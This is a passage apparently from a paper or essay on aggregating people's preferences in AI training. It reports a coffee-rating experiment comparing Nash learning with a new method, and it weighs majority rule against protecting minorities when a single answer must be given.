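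The experiment used people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person. On average over the runs, the best fixed choice for the worst-served group was worth 1.28 times what the group received under Nash learning, and 1.08 times what it received under the new method. Coffee is an easy case, because nobody minds what other people drink. When people's known groups are unrelated to their tastes, the method's worst-case guarantee is no better than that of a single shared answer. Personalisation also fails when people have to share the result, such as a joke told to everyone at a party.

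When everyone must get the same answer, the majoritarian can ask who has the authority to overrule 60% of the population. A developer who chooses B because the minority cares more relies on an estimate of how much everyone cares. Anyone can recount votes, but the 60% would have to trust the developer's estimate. A developer who can overrule a majority to help a minority could also do so for commercial reasons and give the same justification.

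This reply is strongest when people vote on their own affairs, as the groups using the Habermas Machine did. It is weaker for RLHF, since a view held by 60% of the annotators may be held by only a minority of the model's users.

The people affected could also decide in advance when a majority should give way. The five annotators with rotating roles would all agree to a rule that protects whoever has much more at stake. A developer who applied that rule would carry out the group's own decision, even on a prompt where three of the five preferred A.
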